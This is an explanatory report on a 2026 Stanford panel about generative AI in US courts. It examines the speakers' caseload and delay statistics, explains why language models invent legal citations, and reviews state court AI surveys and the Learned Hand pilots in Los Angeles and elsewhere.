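# The Stanford CodeX panel on AI in US courts, April 2026

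## What was the Stanford panel, and who spoke on it?

On April 16, 2026, four speakers at Stanford Law School spent an hour discussing how judges and lawyers in the United States use artificial intelligence. Two had made their careers as California trial judges, one was a law professor, and one had founded a company that sells AI software to courts. Their panel, "Beyond Efficiency: Building Reliability into Courtroom Use of Artificial Intelligence", dealt mostly with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Some judges had started using it to get through heavy caseloads, while lawyers were filing briefs that cited cases the software had made up.

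The panel was part of FutureLaw, the annual conference of CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics. CodeX links Stanford's law school with its computer science department, and its researchers have worked for more than two decades on computational law, the attempt to mechanize legal reasoning, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford's FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026). CodeX (2026) announced the conference as the thirteenth FutureLaw, an all-day event in Stanford's Paul Brest Hall. Other sessions covered the future of law firms and whether AI "reasoning models" really reason. The courtroom panel was scheduled for 9:40 to 10:40 a.m.

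The organizers published their questions on the session page, Stanford Law School's *Beyond Efficiency* (2026). They asked how judges and their staff could safely use AI for routine drafting and research, and what had gone wrong in "the Wingate and Neals cases", in which two federal judges issued orders containing AI-generated errors. They also asked who should bear the cost when a filing contains an invented citation: the party that filed it, the opponent who has to track it down, or the court. The remaining questions concerned access to justice, good practice for judges and lawyers who use AI, and the worry that courts alter their dockets or replace a faulty order with a "corrected" one. The organizers took no position on whether AI in court is good or bad in itself, but they asserted that generative AI is "rapidly becoming a standard tool in American courtrooms", a stronger claim than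 the panel's only sitting judge made about her own court.

### The speakers and their interests

That judge was Yvonne Campos, who presides over a criminal department of the San Diego County Superior Court. According to her conference biography, Stanford Law School's *Hon. Yvonne Campos*, Governor Gray Davis appointed her in 2003, and she had earlier worked as a federal prosecutor. An undated listing in a California legal newspaper, the Daily Journal's *Yvonne Esperanza Campos*, lists her assignment as felony arraignments, the short early hearings at which defendants hear the charges and enter a plea. If she still had that assignment in April, it would help to explain why her docket can, as she said, reach 130 cases in a day, and her workload would be a poor guide to that of a judge who hears long civil trials. Campos is also unusually interested in AI, which her biography says fascinates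 her, and she has lectured on it at Harvard and to several judges' and lawyers' associations.

Erica Yew was a judge on the Santa Clara County Superior Court, in Silicon Valley, from 2001 until January 23, 2026. Nine days later she became chief executive of the American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley, a nonprofit network of local leaders. Stanford Law School's biography, *Erica R. Yew*, lists several posts in the administration of California's courts, including a seat on the Judicial Council, which makes policy for them, and the chair of the Commission on Judicial Performance, which disciplines judges. She has also sat on the board of the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, and she described its AI work to the audience. She therefore knew how courts make rules and had some attachment to the institutions that make them.

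Press coverage introduced Harry Surden as a law professor at the University of Colorado. Stanford Law School's *Harry Surden* also lists Surden as associate director of CodeX, so Surden was one of the hosts too. Before entering academia, Surden worked as a software engineer at Cisco Systems and Bloomberg. Surden supplied two of the panel's national figures, the number of incidents in which lawyers had filed fabricated citations and the share of federal judges who have used AI (over 60%). A Northwestern University survey of federal judges released two weeks before the panel reported the same share.

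Shlomo Klapper had money at stake because he founded and runs Learned Hand, which makes software for judges. According to the LawNext podcast episode *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026), the software organizes case materials, flags places where lawyers mislead, and drafts orders and bench memos, which summarize a case and its arguments. A month before the panel, in the Daily Journal's *Learned Hand founder Shlomo Klapper on AI's role in the judge's chambers* (2026), he argued that courts need the product because they lack resources, their backlogs are growing, and a wave of AI-generated lawsuits will make both problems worse. He made much the same argument at Stanford. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he was the source of the most alarming statistics on court delay and growth in the press coverage.

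His conference biography should also be read with care. Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper* lists Learned Hand as "currently deployed" with the Michigan Supreme Court, the Los Angeles County Superior Court and courts in ten states. News reports described a more limited deployment at the Los Angeles court, the largest trial court in the country. In March the Daily Journal reported that a select group of judges there would begin using the tools, and in April it called the arrangement a pilot.

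None of the four was a federal judge, although Klapper had worked for one. Neither the session page nor the two press reports list a moderator.

### What they discussed, and the record of it

The panelists discussed workload throughout. Campos called state trial courts "the ERs of the legal profession" and said some colleagues use AI to write orders, summarize testimony and check the arithmetic in child support cases, while others distrust the tools or have given up on them. She cited two appellate decisions on fabricated citations, one faulting a lawyer and the other a trial judge. Yew was fairly relaxed about invented citations, which she expected to become less common as tools became more specialized. She worried far more about deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI and presented as genuine. She expected them to become too good for a human reviewer to catch,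 and noted that a party can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. A wealthy client can hire an expert to examine a file, but a self-represented litigant (a party without a lawyer) usually cannot, so she proposed that courts work with universities to keep a bank of experts on call. She also described "bootstrapping", in which someone files a forged property title with a county recording office and the office certifies it as a public record, so it looks inherently reliable when it reaches a court. Klapper predicted that cheaper legal services would bring the courts more cases. More hopefully, Yew mentioned a Florida chatbot that guides people without lawyers through court filings in several languages.

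Two journalists wrote most of what the public can read about the hour-long panel. Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026), published on the news site Broadband Breakfast the day of the panel, is the fuller report and covers all four speakers. Jack Needham's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026), published in the Daily Journal on April 20, quotes Campos and Yew at length and leaves Surden out. The articles give rather different impressions of Campos's court, though both can be true. Saxena stressed how few of Campos's colleagues would discuss AI at all and how some had abandoned it over inaccurate answers, whereas Needham led with what judges were doing with it. Neither article mentions the Wingate and Neals cases or "corrected" orders, although the organizers had put both topics on the program.

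Several figures and case names in the press accounts need correcting against court records and official statistics, but it is harder to establish who made the mistakes. Saxena only paraphrased the panel, so a wrong number in that report could have come from the speaker or the reporter. Needham's long quotations are more reliable evidence of what Campos and Yew said, though they cover only part of the hour.

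### State courts and federal courts

The United States has a federal court system and a separate system in every state. Federal courts hear cases that arise under federal law and some disputes between citizens of different states. Nearly everything else goes to state courts, including most crime, divorce, child support, evictions and debt collection. State courts receive more than 95% of all cases filed in the country, a figure that Court News Ohio attributes to the National Center for State Courts. According to the center's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), state courts handle roughly 70 million cases a year.

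Many of those cases are small. Traffic infractions made up about 46% of incoming state cases in 2024, according to the State Justice Institute, which funds projects in state courts. Without them, some 38 million state cases would remain. If the 95% figure is right, there are fewer than 4 million federal cases, so the states would still have about nine cases in ten.

Each system has trial courts, where judges and juries hear evidence and decide what happened, and appeal courts, where judges review the written record for legal mistakes. Appeal judges usually sit in panels of three or more and hear no witnesses. An appeal court's published rulings bind the trial courts below it. The federal system has 94 district trial courts and 13 courts of appeals, with the Supreme Court above them. The states together have around 16,000 trial courts, about 46 intermediate appeal courts and 52 courts of last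 resort, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal and State Courts*. Despite their name, California's "Superior Courts", where Campos sits and Yew used to, are the ordinary trial courts, one to a county.

Four kinds of judge matter for any survey of the federal bench. District judges run trials in the district courts, and appeals judges, also called circuit judges, review their decisions. The president nominates both and the Senate confirms them, normally for life. Magistrate judges take on part of the district courts' work, issuing search warrants, setting bail, conducting first hearings in criminal cases and handling many pretrial disputes in civil ones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the district judges choose them by majority vote, for eight years if they work full time and four if they work part time. Bankruptcy judges sit in a specialized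 court attached to each district. State judges reach the bench in more varied ways, and many must face voters. A governor appointed Campos, who then kept her seat in the elections of 2006, 2012, 2018 and 2024, according to *Judicial Forum*, a program from the National Association of Women Judges.

The difference most relevant to AI is staff. A law clerk is a lawyer, often a recent graduate on a contract of a year or two, who works for a judge. Clerks read the parties' filings, check that the cases they cite support the argument, research the law and draft opinions for the judge to revise. Klapper did this job for Judge Steven Menashi of the federal appeals court in New York. Federal district and appeals judges generally have a small team of clerks. Many state trial judges have none of their own, so they share a few research attorneys with the rest of the courthouse or do the research themselves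 between hearings. The main reason is cost, since states and counties pay for these courts and have many judges to staff. AI companies now offer judges software that does work close to a law clerk's. It appeals most where clerks are scarce, but a judge without clerks also has nobody to check what it produces.

### Why AI invents citations

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products run on large language models. Developers train these models to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. When a user types a request, the model calculates the probability of each possible next fragment of text, adds one of the likelier fragments to its answer, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Further training makes the answers more helpful and more accurate, but the model still produces text that is likely given what came before, and that text can be false.

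Legal citations expose this weakness because they follow a strict pattern. The citation *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), refers to volume 347, page 483 of the Supreme Court's official reports. That case appears so often in training text that a model will almost always reproduce the citation correctly. A little-known ruling on child support may appear once or never. A model asked for a case on such a point can still produce two plausible surnames, a volume, a page and a year, because it has learned the format from a vast number of real examples. Unless the product also runs a search, nothing in the process checks whether the case exists. Lawyers call the results hallucinations, which a speaker in Stanford Law School's *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment* defines as "things that don't exist". A model can also attribute a fabricated quotation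 to a real case, and anyone who only confirms that the case exists will miss the error.

Legal AI tools try to prevent both errors by searching first. For example, CoCounsel, from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, finds relevant rulings in a database of real cases and has a language model answer from their text, with links to the sources. The model may be the same one that powers a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. General-purpose tools can now search too, but they usually search the open web, where many rulings are missing or hard to find. Searching makes an invented case much less likely, but a model can still misread or misquote a real ruling, so someone still has to check the answer against the source.

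This makes Yew's optimism about specialized tools reasonable, as long as people use them. Campos's account suggests that people under time pressure may not. She told the audience that some of her colleagues still turned to Gemini or ChatGPT for quick legal research because they couldn't wait the ten minutes CoCounsel took to answer.

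## How heavy are the caseloads the panel described?

The panelists attributed judges' interest in AI mainly to workload. Saxena reported them as saying that judges handle more than 100 cases on some mornings, three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer, eight in ten state court hearings are delayed, and federal court filings have grown 346% since 2004. The first figure fits what Campos said about her own courtroom. The other three look like sound statistics about something narrower, which either a speaker or the reporter overgeneralized.

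### A hundred cases in a morning

Campos said her caseload ranges from one to 130 cases a day, according to the Daily Journal. If she spends six hours on the bench, she would have an average of 2 minutes 46 seconds for each of 130 cases. With 100 cases in a three-hour morning, the average would be 1 minute 48 seconds. The actual time per case is shorter, because some of those hours go to waiting for interpreters, for lawyers who are busy in another courtroom and for deputies bringing defendants from the jail.

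A judge can get through so many because a "case" on a list like this is usually one short step in a longer case. At a felony arraignment, which may still be Campos's assignment, the judge takes the plea, checks that the defendant has a lawyer, decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail, and sets the next date. Some entries take less time. If a defendant doesn't show up, the judge can issue a warrant and move on, and if a lawyer needs more time, the judge picks a new date. Courts handle traffic tickets, small claims, evictions and debt collection similarly, and many of the civil cases end when the person being sued never responds and loses by default. But a judge in the middle of a trial may hear nothing else all day, which is presumably why Campos's range starts at one.

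These short hearings can still have serious consequences. A criminal case can put someone in jail even before trial, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (2024). However, most of the 11 million public safety cases filed in 2022 were misdemeanors such as shoplifting or drug offenses.

Campos's busiest days are far from typical. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *State of the Courts Report 2024* is based on a November 2023 poll of 223 judges and court staff in state, county and municipal courts. The judges took part in an average of 55 hearings a week, which would leave about 33 minutes for each at six hours a day. Only 15% of the judges had more than 100 hearings a week, and 40% had 20 or fewer. If a case on Campos's docket is roughly equivalent to a hearing in the poll, she hears more in a 130-case day than about 85% of those judges did in a week.

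A crowded docket probably encourages AI use mostly by leaving judges little time for work outside the courtroom. A judge who is in court for six hours has to read, research and write before court, after it or over lunch, and Campos's colleagues told her they were trying AI for those tasks.

### Three-quarters of litigants without a lawyer

Saxena's article gives no source for this figure. The most likely source is *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts*, a 2015 study by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). The study covered civil cases that courts in ten urban counties closed in 2012 and 2013. In 76% of them, at least one party, usually the defendant, had no lawyer.

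That is a share of cases, and the share of litigants is almost certainly lower. If 76 of 100 two-party lawsuits involve at least one person without a lawyer, then between 76 and 152 of the 200 litigants lack one, or 38% to 76%. The share would reach 76% only if both sides lacked a lawyer in all 76 cases. Usually only the defendant did, so the true share must have been closer to 38%. Typically, a company with a lawyer sues a person without one over an unpaid debt.

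The study also left out criminal cases. A defendant who faces prison has a constitutional right to a lawyer, and the government must provide one if the defendant cannot pay. Most people at a felony arraignment therefore have a lawyer or are about to get one. Saxena's article mentions the judge with 100 cases and the litigants without lawyers in the same sentence, but they are largely in different courtrooms.

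More recent, indirect evidence suggests that the number of people without lawyers is growing. NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* draws on preliminary figures from about 20 states and territories, where contract cases rose from roughly 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025 and small claims rose from about 671,000 to nearly 1 million. Suits by sellers, which are largely debt collection, rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025 in the dozen jurisdictions that report them separately. Defendants in such cases seldom have lawyers, so unless that has changed, courts are seeing many more people without one. Court staff in focus groups for Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) also said they were seeing more self-represented litigants.

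The amount of work these litigants create for a judge varies widely. Someone who never answers a debt claim takes almost none of the judge's time, while someone who contests an eviction without a lawyer may need every step explained. As a rough discount, the federal appeals courts count a new appeal by a person without a lawyer as one-third of a case when they measure their own workload, according to federal appeals judge Timothy Tymkovich's testimony to Congress for the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body (Tymkovich (2025), in *Statement of the Honorable Timothy Tymkovich*).

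### Eight in ten hearings delayed

Klapper's figure on delays probably comes from a November 2022 survey of 201 judges and court professionals by Thomson Reuters, the publisher that sells CoCounsel and other software to courts. The company's 2023 press release, *Digital transformation critical to the future of the U.S. justice system*, said that 79% of state and municipal judges had experienced delays in their hearings. ABA Journal's *US court system is facing delays, backlogs and workforce shortages, report says* was more exact, reporting that the 79% were respondents who took part in hearings every week and said that delays of more than 15 minutes had affected their hearings.

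A judge with one late hearing in a week therefore counted toward the 79% as much as one whose hearings were all late. According to the press release, the average judge had about ten late hearings a week, or "almost 20%" of the total. Thomson Reuters Institute's 2024 report put the average at 17% for 2022 and 19% for 2023. By these figures, fewer than one hearing in five was late, while Saxena's article reports Klapper as saying four in five were.

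The link to the 2022 poll is an inference. Later editions asked similar questions and got similar answers, so any of them could be the source. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025), a survey of 443 judges and court professionals, 77% said they had delays of 15 minutes or more in a typical week, which also rounds to eight in ten. The full answers show that this total gives little information about the hearings themselves.

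| Share of hearings delayed by about 15 minutes or more | November 2022 | November 2023 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 24% | 22% |
| 1–10% | 45% | 37% | 37% |
| 11–20% | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| 21–30% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Over 30% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

In all three years, the most common answer was that 10% of hearings or fewer ran late. More than half of the 79% gave that answer in 2022. But the polls show a real problem in some courts, since about a fifth of respondents in 2023 and 2025 said that over 30% of their hearings ran late.

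These delays are also measured in minutes, and they usually happen because someone fails to appear. In 2023, 63% of respondents named failure to appear in person as a main cause, 39% named failure to appear at a virtual hearing, and only 7% named case backlogs. Software that drafts orders, such as Klapper's, would do little about defendants who don't appear. Late hearings also seem to have less effect on other cases than before. In 2023, 25% of respondents said that late hearings always or often affected other cases that week, down from 32% a year earlier.

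The 2025 survey asked separately about continuances, or postponements to another day, which are a more serious form of delay. Of the respondents, 24% said that case delays and continuances had increased over the past two years, and 18% said they had decreased.

### Federal filings and the 346%

U.S. Courts' *Courts Need More Judgeships, Judge Tells Congress* (2025) gives 346% as the increase in civil cases pending for more than three years, not in filings. The number of these cases rose from 18,280 in March 2004 to 81,617 in March 2024, the same period that Klapper gave.

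Filings have grown far more slowly. District court filings rose 30% from 1990 to 2022, according to Tymkovich. According to U.S. Courts (2025), new civil cases rose 4% between 2016 and 2025, from 291,851 to 303,563. Over the same nine years, the number of criminal defendants rose 2.3% and new appeals fell by almost a third, from 60,357 to 41,824.

The number of old cases has risen slightly since the testimony. It was 85,476 on March 31, 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A* (2026), which lists the cases by judge. New Jersey's federal district court had 50,610 of them, or 59% of the national total. Judge Michael Shipp had 35,696 of the New Jersey cases and Judge Claire Cecchi had 11,396. Most of their colleagues there had fewer than 100 each.

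Only mass litigation could plausibly explain totals like these. When thousands of people across the country sue over the same product, a panel of federal judges can send all the cases to one judge for the stages before trial, which is called multidistrict litigation. The table doesn't list the lawsuits, but Shipp oversees the national litigation over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, which very probably makes up nearly all of his total. The judge in such litigation settles shared questions once for all the cases, such as which scientific experts may testify, and may hold a few test trials to help the two sides agree on a settlement. The work is heavy, but far less than 35,696 separate lawsuits would require. A single settlement could also remove tens of thousands of cases from the count without any change in how fast the rest of the courts work.

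Without the two New Jersey judges, the national count would be 38,384, still about twice the 2004 total. The comparison is rough because the 2004 figure may also include mass litigation, and other judges in the 2026 table have totals in the hundreds or low thousands. The total number of unfinished civil cases, however, fell 19.3% in a year, to 432,923 in 2025, because the courts closed about 104,000 more cases than they received.

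Tymkovich offered better evidence that federal courts are slow. In some of the busiest districts, a civil case that goes to trial now takes four or five years, compared with less than 22 months two decades earlier. The median felony case took just under 7 months in the year to March 2019 and more than 11 months five years later. Congress requires courts to put criminal cases first, so a slowdown in felony cases suggests that the strain goes beyond product lawsuits. But the pandemic fell in the middle of those five years, and Tymkovich gave these figures while asking for more judges.

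### Where the bills for new judges stand

Klapper was right about judges. Congress sets the number of federal judgeships, and it last passed a comprehensive bill to add more in 1990. Smaller bills had created 34 more district judgeships by 2003, but Congress added none between then and February 2025, when Tymkovich testified.

In 2024 Congress passed the JUDGES Act, which would have created new district judgeships in stages over ten years, but President Biden vetoed it on December 23. The administration had argued that the judgeships were unnecessary, that Congress had not fully considered the help that semi-retired "senior" judges and magistrate judges already give, and that some of the new posts would go to states whose senators had kept existing vacancies open. Tymkovich replied that the judiciary's method already counts that help and assumes every vacancy is filled, so the courts would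 want the new posts even if no seats were empty. A separate law, which passed the House 390–0, made ten temporary judgeships permanent, which kept those courts from losing judges.

The House Judiciary Committee approved a new version, the JUDGES Act of 2025, on March 5, 2025. It would create 65 permanent district judgeships and one temporary one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recommendation for New U.S. Circuit and District Court Judgeships* (2025). As of April 8, 2025, it was one of at least six proposals before Congress, and none had become law. By then, the Judicial Conference had asked for 69 permanent judgeships in 25 district courts, including 12 in the district that covers Los Angeles. It had also asked for two on the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states.

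The request also shows how uneven the federal load is. The Conference uses "weighted filings", which count a complicated case for more than a simple one, and it normally recommends another judge only when a district has more than 430 per judgeship. In the year to September 2024, the median district had 411, and 39 of the 91 districts were above the threshold. Mass litigation distorts this measure too. The Northern District of Florida had 4,357 weighted filings per judgeship, more than ten times the median, because of product liability suits.

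### State caseloads since the pandemic

None of those bills would help Campos or her colleagues, because Congress doesn't set the number of state judges. State court totals also fit poorly with the "surge" in the headline of Saxena's article. State courts took in 83.2 million cases in 2019 and 64.6 million in 2022, according to NCSC's *Court Statistics Project releases trial court caseload trends* (2024). Traffic cases, which fell from 39 million to 26.8 million according to 2Civility's *Study Finds State Court Caseloads Are Trending Toward Pre-Pandemic Levels*, account for about two-thirds of the drop. The total has since risen to roughly 70 million a year. In 2026 Thomson Reuters Institute, using NCSC data, reported that caseloads fell 27% between 2012 and 2024 and were still below their pre-pandemic level.

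People who work in these courts nevertheless tend to say that their caseloads are growing. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 45% of respondents reported an increase over the previous two years and 12% reported a decrease. Filings were climbing back from a low point during those two years, so a court can be busier than it was in 2023 and still have fewer cases than in 2019.

The kind of work has also changed, which totals don't show. Losing 12 million traffic cases saves judges relatively little time, because most tickets need little or none of their attention. Contract cases, by contrast, rose 11% in 2024, according to the State Justice Institute's *Court Statistics Project Releases Data*. In the preliminary 2025 figures from about 20 states and territories, civil filings grew faster than criminal ones for the fourth year running. Clearance rates, which compare the cases a court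 finishes with those it takes in, had started to fall after several years of improvement. NCSC treats this as a possible early warning and cautions that the data are incomplete.

The same caseload is harder to handle with fewer staff. In 2025, 68% of respondents said their court had been short of staff in the past year, and 39% said the issues they dealt with had become more complex, while 4% said they had become less so. But more respondents reported smaller backlogs (35%) than larger ones (20%).

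The evidence of heavy pressure is therefore much stronger for some courtrooms than for courts as a whole. In the 2025 survey, 55% of judges and law clerks said they had enough time to do everything they wanted to in their job. Among all respondents, 67% of those who worked 40 to 45 hours a week said they had enough time, compared with only 12% of those who worked more than 50 hours. This last group made up 13% of respondents, and the survey doesn't show whether they had more cases, less help or slower systems.

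## How are state judges using AI?

Campos had recently polled her San Diego colleagues about AI. The bench has 135 judges and one commissioner, a court officer who takes on some of the judges' work. She estimated that 10% to 12% of them replied, or about 14 to 16 people. In the remarks the Daily Journal quoted, she gave no count for any particular use, so it is unclear how many judges she meant by "some."

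The judges had started using CoCounsel and Microsoft's Copilot for orders, testimony summaries and legal research. The court has Copilot because it already uses Microsoft's office software. Some judges preferred Claude for child support arithmetic because they wanted something "quick and dirty".

The poll shows what a few judges do, but not how common AI use is. If all 16 respondents used AI and no other judges did, 12% of the bench would be using it. The share could be much higher if judges who didn't reply also use AI. The replies could overstate or understate AI use, since enthusiasts like to talk about a new tool, but a judge who drafts orders with a chatbot may not want colleagues to know.

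Some judges still took quick legal questions to Gemini or ChatGPT because they answered faster than CoCounsel. On Campos's busiest days, a case gets less than three minutes, so three or four cases fit in the ten minutes CoCounsel needed for an answer. A judge who plans ahead can do something else while a search runs, but that doesn't help when two lawyers are waiting for a ruling. Some of the delay probably comes from searching for real rulings. A general-purpose chatbot can skip that search and reply in seconds, but the judge then has to look up every case it cites. If finding and reading a ruling takes five minutes, checking two citations uses up all the time saved.

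Campos said other colleagues worried about their data. They didn't want "the algorithms leaking stuff about them for free" and wanted to own their prompts. That concern is reasonable, because a judge's questions to a chatbot can reveal private facts about the parties and show which way a case is going before they know. The other complaint was accuracy, which had led some to give up on the tools.

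### Checking a child support calculation

California sets child support by a formula, so checking the math seems like a safe use of AI. Under Family Code section 4055, monthly support is K × [HN − (H% × TN)]. HN is the higher earner's monthly income after taxes and certain other deductions, TN is both parents' combined net monthly income, and H% is the share of time the child spends with the higher earner. K is the fraction of income that goes to support. For one child, when TN is between about $5,000 and $10,000 and H% is 50% or less, K is 0.25 × (1 + H%).

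Suppose one parent has a net income of $4,000 a month, the other has $2,400, and their only child spends 20% of the time with the higher earner. K is then 0.30, and support is 0.30 × (4,000 − 0.20 × 6,400), or $816 a month.

Any current model can do that sum. The inputs are harder to get right, because the judge usually starts from gross income and has to account for taxes. The Daily Journal's *Common mistakes in family law matters* warns about self-employment income entered as wages and tax exemptions credited to the wrong parent. Self-employed people pay both the worker's and the employer's share of payroll taxes, so entering their income as wages overstates their net income. If that adds $200 to the higher earner's net income in the example, support comes out at $816 a month instead of $768, and that parent overpays by $48. A dispute about time matters more. If the child actually spends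 30% of the time with the higher earner, support should be $676. Claude would confirm $816 in either case, because the arithmetic is correct for the numbers it was given.

A chatbot can also apply an old version of the formula. California changed the income bands for K in September 2024. At a combined net income of $8,000, the earlier version uses 0.225 instead of the current 0.25, which makes support 10% too low. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires courts' official calculators to be accurate to within 1%. The council tests each calculator before certifying it, and developers must apply every year for renewal.

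California law may prohibit judges from using Claude for this. Public.Law's *Family Code section 3830* forbids courts to use "any computer software to assist in determining" the amount of support unless the software meets the Judicial Council of California's standards. The council's 2026 proposal to amend the calculator rules describes the ban in similarly broad terms. A judge could argue that Claude only rechecks an amount that a certified calculator has already produced, but a check is useful only if it might change the amount, which sounds a lot like assisting. Whether the statute covers chatbots seems to be an open question, and Campos doesn't say whether her colleagues had considered it.

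The safer check is to run a certified calculator again and compare each entry with the pay stubs, tax returns and parenting schedule. Reading those documents takes most of the time. If reading them takes five minutes, pasting the figures into Claude afterward adds perhaps another minute and guards against an arithmetic error the calculator is very unlikely to make. Claude could save more time by comparing the documents with the entries itself, but the judge would have to upload a family's financial records.

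### Two surveys of state courts

Better numbers come from two online surveys that the Thomson Reuters Institute ran with the National Center for State Courts. The first, in March and April 2025, had 443 respondents, 59% of them judges or law clerks and the rest mostly administrators and other staff. The second, published in August 2026, had only 116 respondents, supplemented by two focus groups.

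| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 443 | 116 |
| Court already uses AI | 17% (uses generative AI) | Just over 10% (has integrated AI into operations or workflows) |
| Court plans to start within 12 months | 17% | 17% |
| Court provides AI training | 25% | 39% |
| Hours a week respondents expected AI to save them in the near term | 2.8 (a year ahead) | About 3 (this year) |
| Hours a week they expected it to save in five years | 8.8 | More than 9 |

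The apparent fall in adoption is almost certainly not real. "Integrated into operations" is a stricter test than "uses". Also, with 116 respondents, a figure of 10% has a margin of error of more than five points even if the sample was random, and neither report says it was.

In the 2026 survey, the Thomson Reuters Institute also found that an "overwhelming majority" of respondents already used AI in their own work, mostly through publicly available tools such as ChatGPT. About half of the judges and law clerks used it for legal research, or roughly 34 people if judges and clerks made up the same share of respondents as in 2025. Only 2% of all respondents used AI for scheduling, although many named scheduling as labor-intensive.

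People who work in state courts therefore seem to be using AI well before their courts provide it, as in San Diego. Some may be breaking their court's rules. In the 2025 survey, 70% of respondents said their court didn't allow employees to use AI tools for court business, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute, and most of those courts probably didn't change their policy within about a year.

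Training is spreading, but only 11% of respondents in 2026 said their court both provided it and required it for their role. About a third said they were not at all knowledgeable about AI. When asked what held courts back, two-thirds named data security and two-thirds named hallucinations or other errors, the same worries Campos heard from her colleagues. About half named a lack of training. One judge described losing a clerk for lack of funding and using AI to transcribe hearings and analyze them against case law. This is one anecdote, but it is unusually direct support for the panel's claim that judges turn to AI because they are short of help.

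Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel to courts, and both reports urge courts to move faster on AI. The advice is more suspect than the survey counts, because a company trying to exaggerate demand would be unlikely to report that 70% of respondents worked in courts that banned the product. The expected time savings, however, are useful for marketing and are only respondents' guesses. In 2026, judges and law clerks guessed just over two hours a week, less than other staff did.

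The National Center for State Courts' consortium with Thomson Reuters interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states in October and November 2025. The center's *Judicial use of generative AI* describes them as early adopters, so it is not surprising that all 13 used the technology. They agreed that a judge must make the final decision, and they named efficiency as the main benefit. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the gain was greatest in administrative work, such as planning legal education events and drafting speeches, where a mistake would not harm a litigant.

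### Learned Hand in Los Angeles

The best-documented official project in a state trial court is the Los Angeles pilot of Learned Hand, the product Klapper's company sells. A judge or research attorney uploads the papers in a case. The software then organizes the record to suit the type of motion, researches the law, analyzes the arguments, drafts a document and checks its citations. It combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and can use samples of a judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

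In its March announcement, Learned Hand listed two safeguards against errors. The software checks its output several times, and it links what it writes to the source material in the case file. The links are probably more useful, because a model that checks a draft may repeat the mistake of the model that wrote it, whereas a judge can click through and read the original. Neither safeguard helps much with omissions. If a summary leaves out the one paragraph of a declaration that should decide the motion, it won't include a link to that paragraph either.

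The pilot began in February 2026 and is due to last a year. It gives access to six civil judges, out of the court's nearly 600 judicial officers, and to their research attorneys. The contract is worth roughly $314,000, or about $52,000 per judge, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. For now the court limits the tool to certain civil motions, but the contract includes a plan to test it in criminal, family and probate cases.

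The list includes two kinds of criminal motion: motions to suppress, which ask the judge to keep evidence out of the trial, and convicted people's requests for relief after trial. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called the use of AI on these motions the "greatest concern", since an error could send the wrong person to prison or let a guilty one go. A Los Angeles judge who spoke anonymously worried that judges might treat the software's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said the tool would stay in the civil division until the court's leaders were comfortable with it.

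Accounts of how the judges use the tool conflict. Slayton told CalMatters that they mainly use it to research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions California judges often post before a hearing so that lawyers know what to argue about. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing the tool, also described using AI to help with drafting (Wu, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, The Washington Post, April 2026). But in June Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil judges, said that fears of judges using generative AI to draft orders were misplaced and "not true" (*LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?*, Daily Journal, 2026).

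A court spokesperson said judges were testing the tool on motions they had already decided, separately from live cases. A practice draft of a ruling in a closed matter isn't an order, so Slayton and Riff could both be right. But the contract allows testing on live cases, and the court wouldn't say whether parties knew the tool was being tested on their cases. The court's AI policy requires disclosure only when AI has written an entire document.

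The court reviews the pilot every quarter and says it holds the software to the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and neutral writing. It hasn't explained how it scores the software against those standards. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias. It had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilot, and it seems to have published none by early December 2026.

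### Other pilots and a place to practice

Riverside County's court, east of Los Angeles, is running a cheaper, $10,000 test of the same product. Seven civil and probate attorneys on the court's staff use it to draft research memos for judges, and the court says it doesn't use it for tentative rulings. The court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, described the attorneys as "kicking the tires". In emails that CalMatters obtained, Klapper proposed starting with one common civil motion and expanding quickly, and he asked the court which tasks "generate the most pain". A court executive named disputes over evidence-sharing and attorney fees. For criminal cases, the court named those with the largest paper records, including challenges to death sentences.

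Michigan's Supreme Court piloted the software before signing a contract in August 2025. Staff compared its output with the court's own work from past cases, according to Learned Hand (2025). This was a sensible design because the court had already done the research properly and the software's mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. But the company's announcement includes no error rate or measure of time. In Florida, the 14th Circuit Court has been testing AI tools on old and active cases. Its chief judge, Christopher Patterson, told Wu that preliminary results were "very positive", but he gave no figures either.

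Most courts with official AI tools have bought more ordinary products. Of the 51 California trial courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests, about a dozen said they were using AI products from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Michael Navin, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, said judges' adoption of AI nationally is "real, but it's early".

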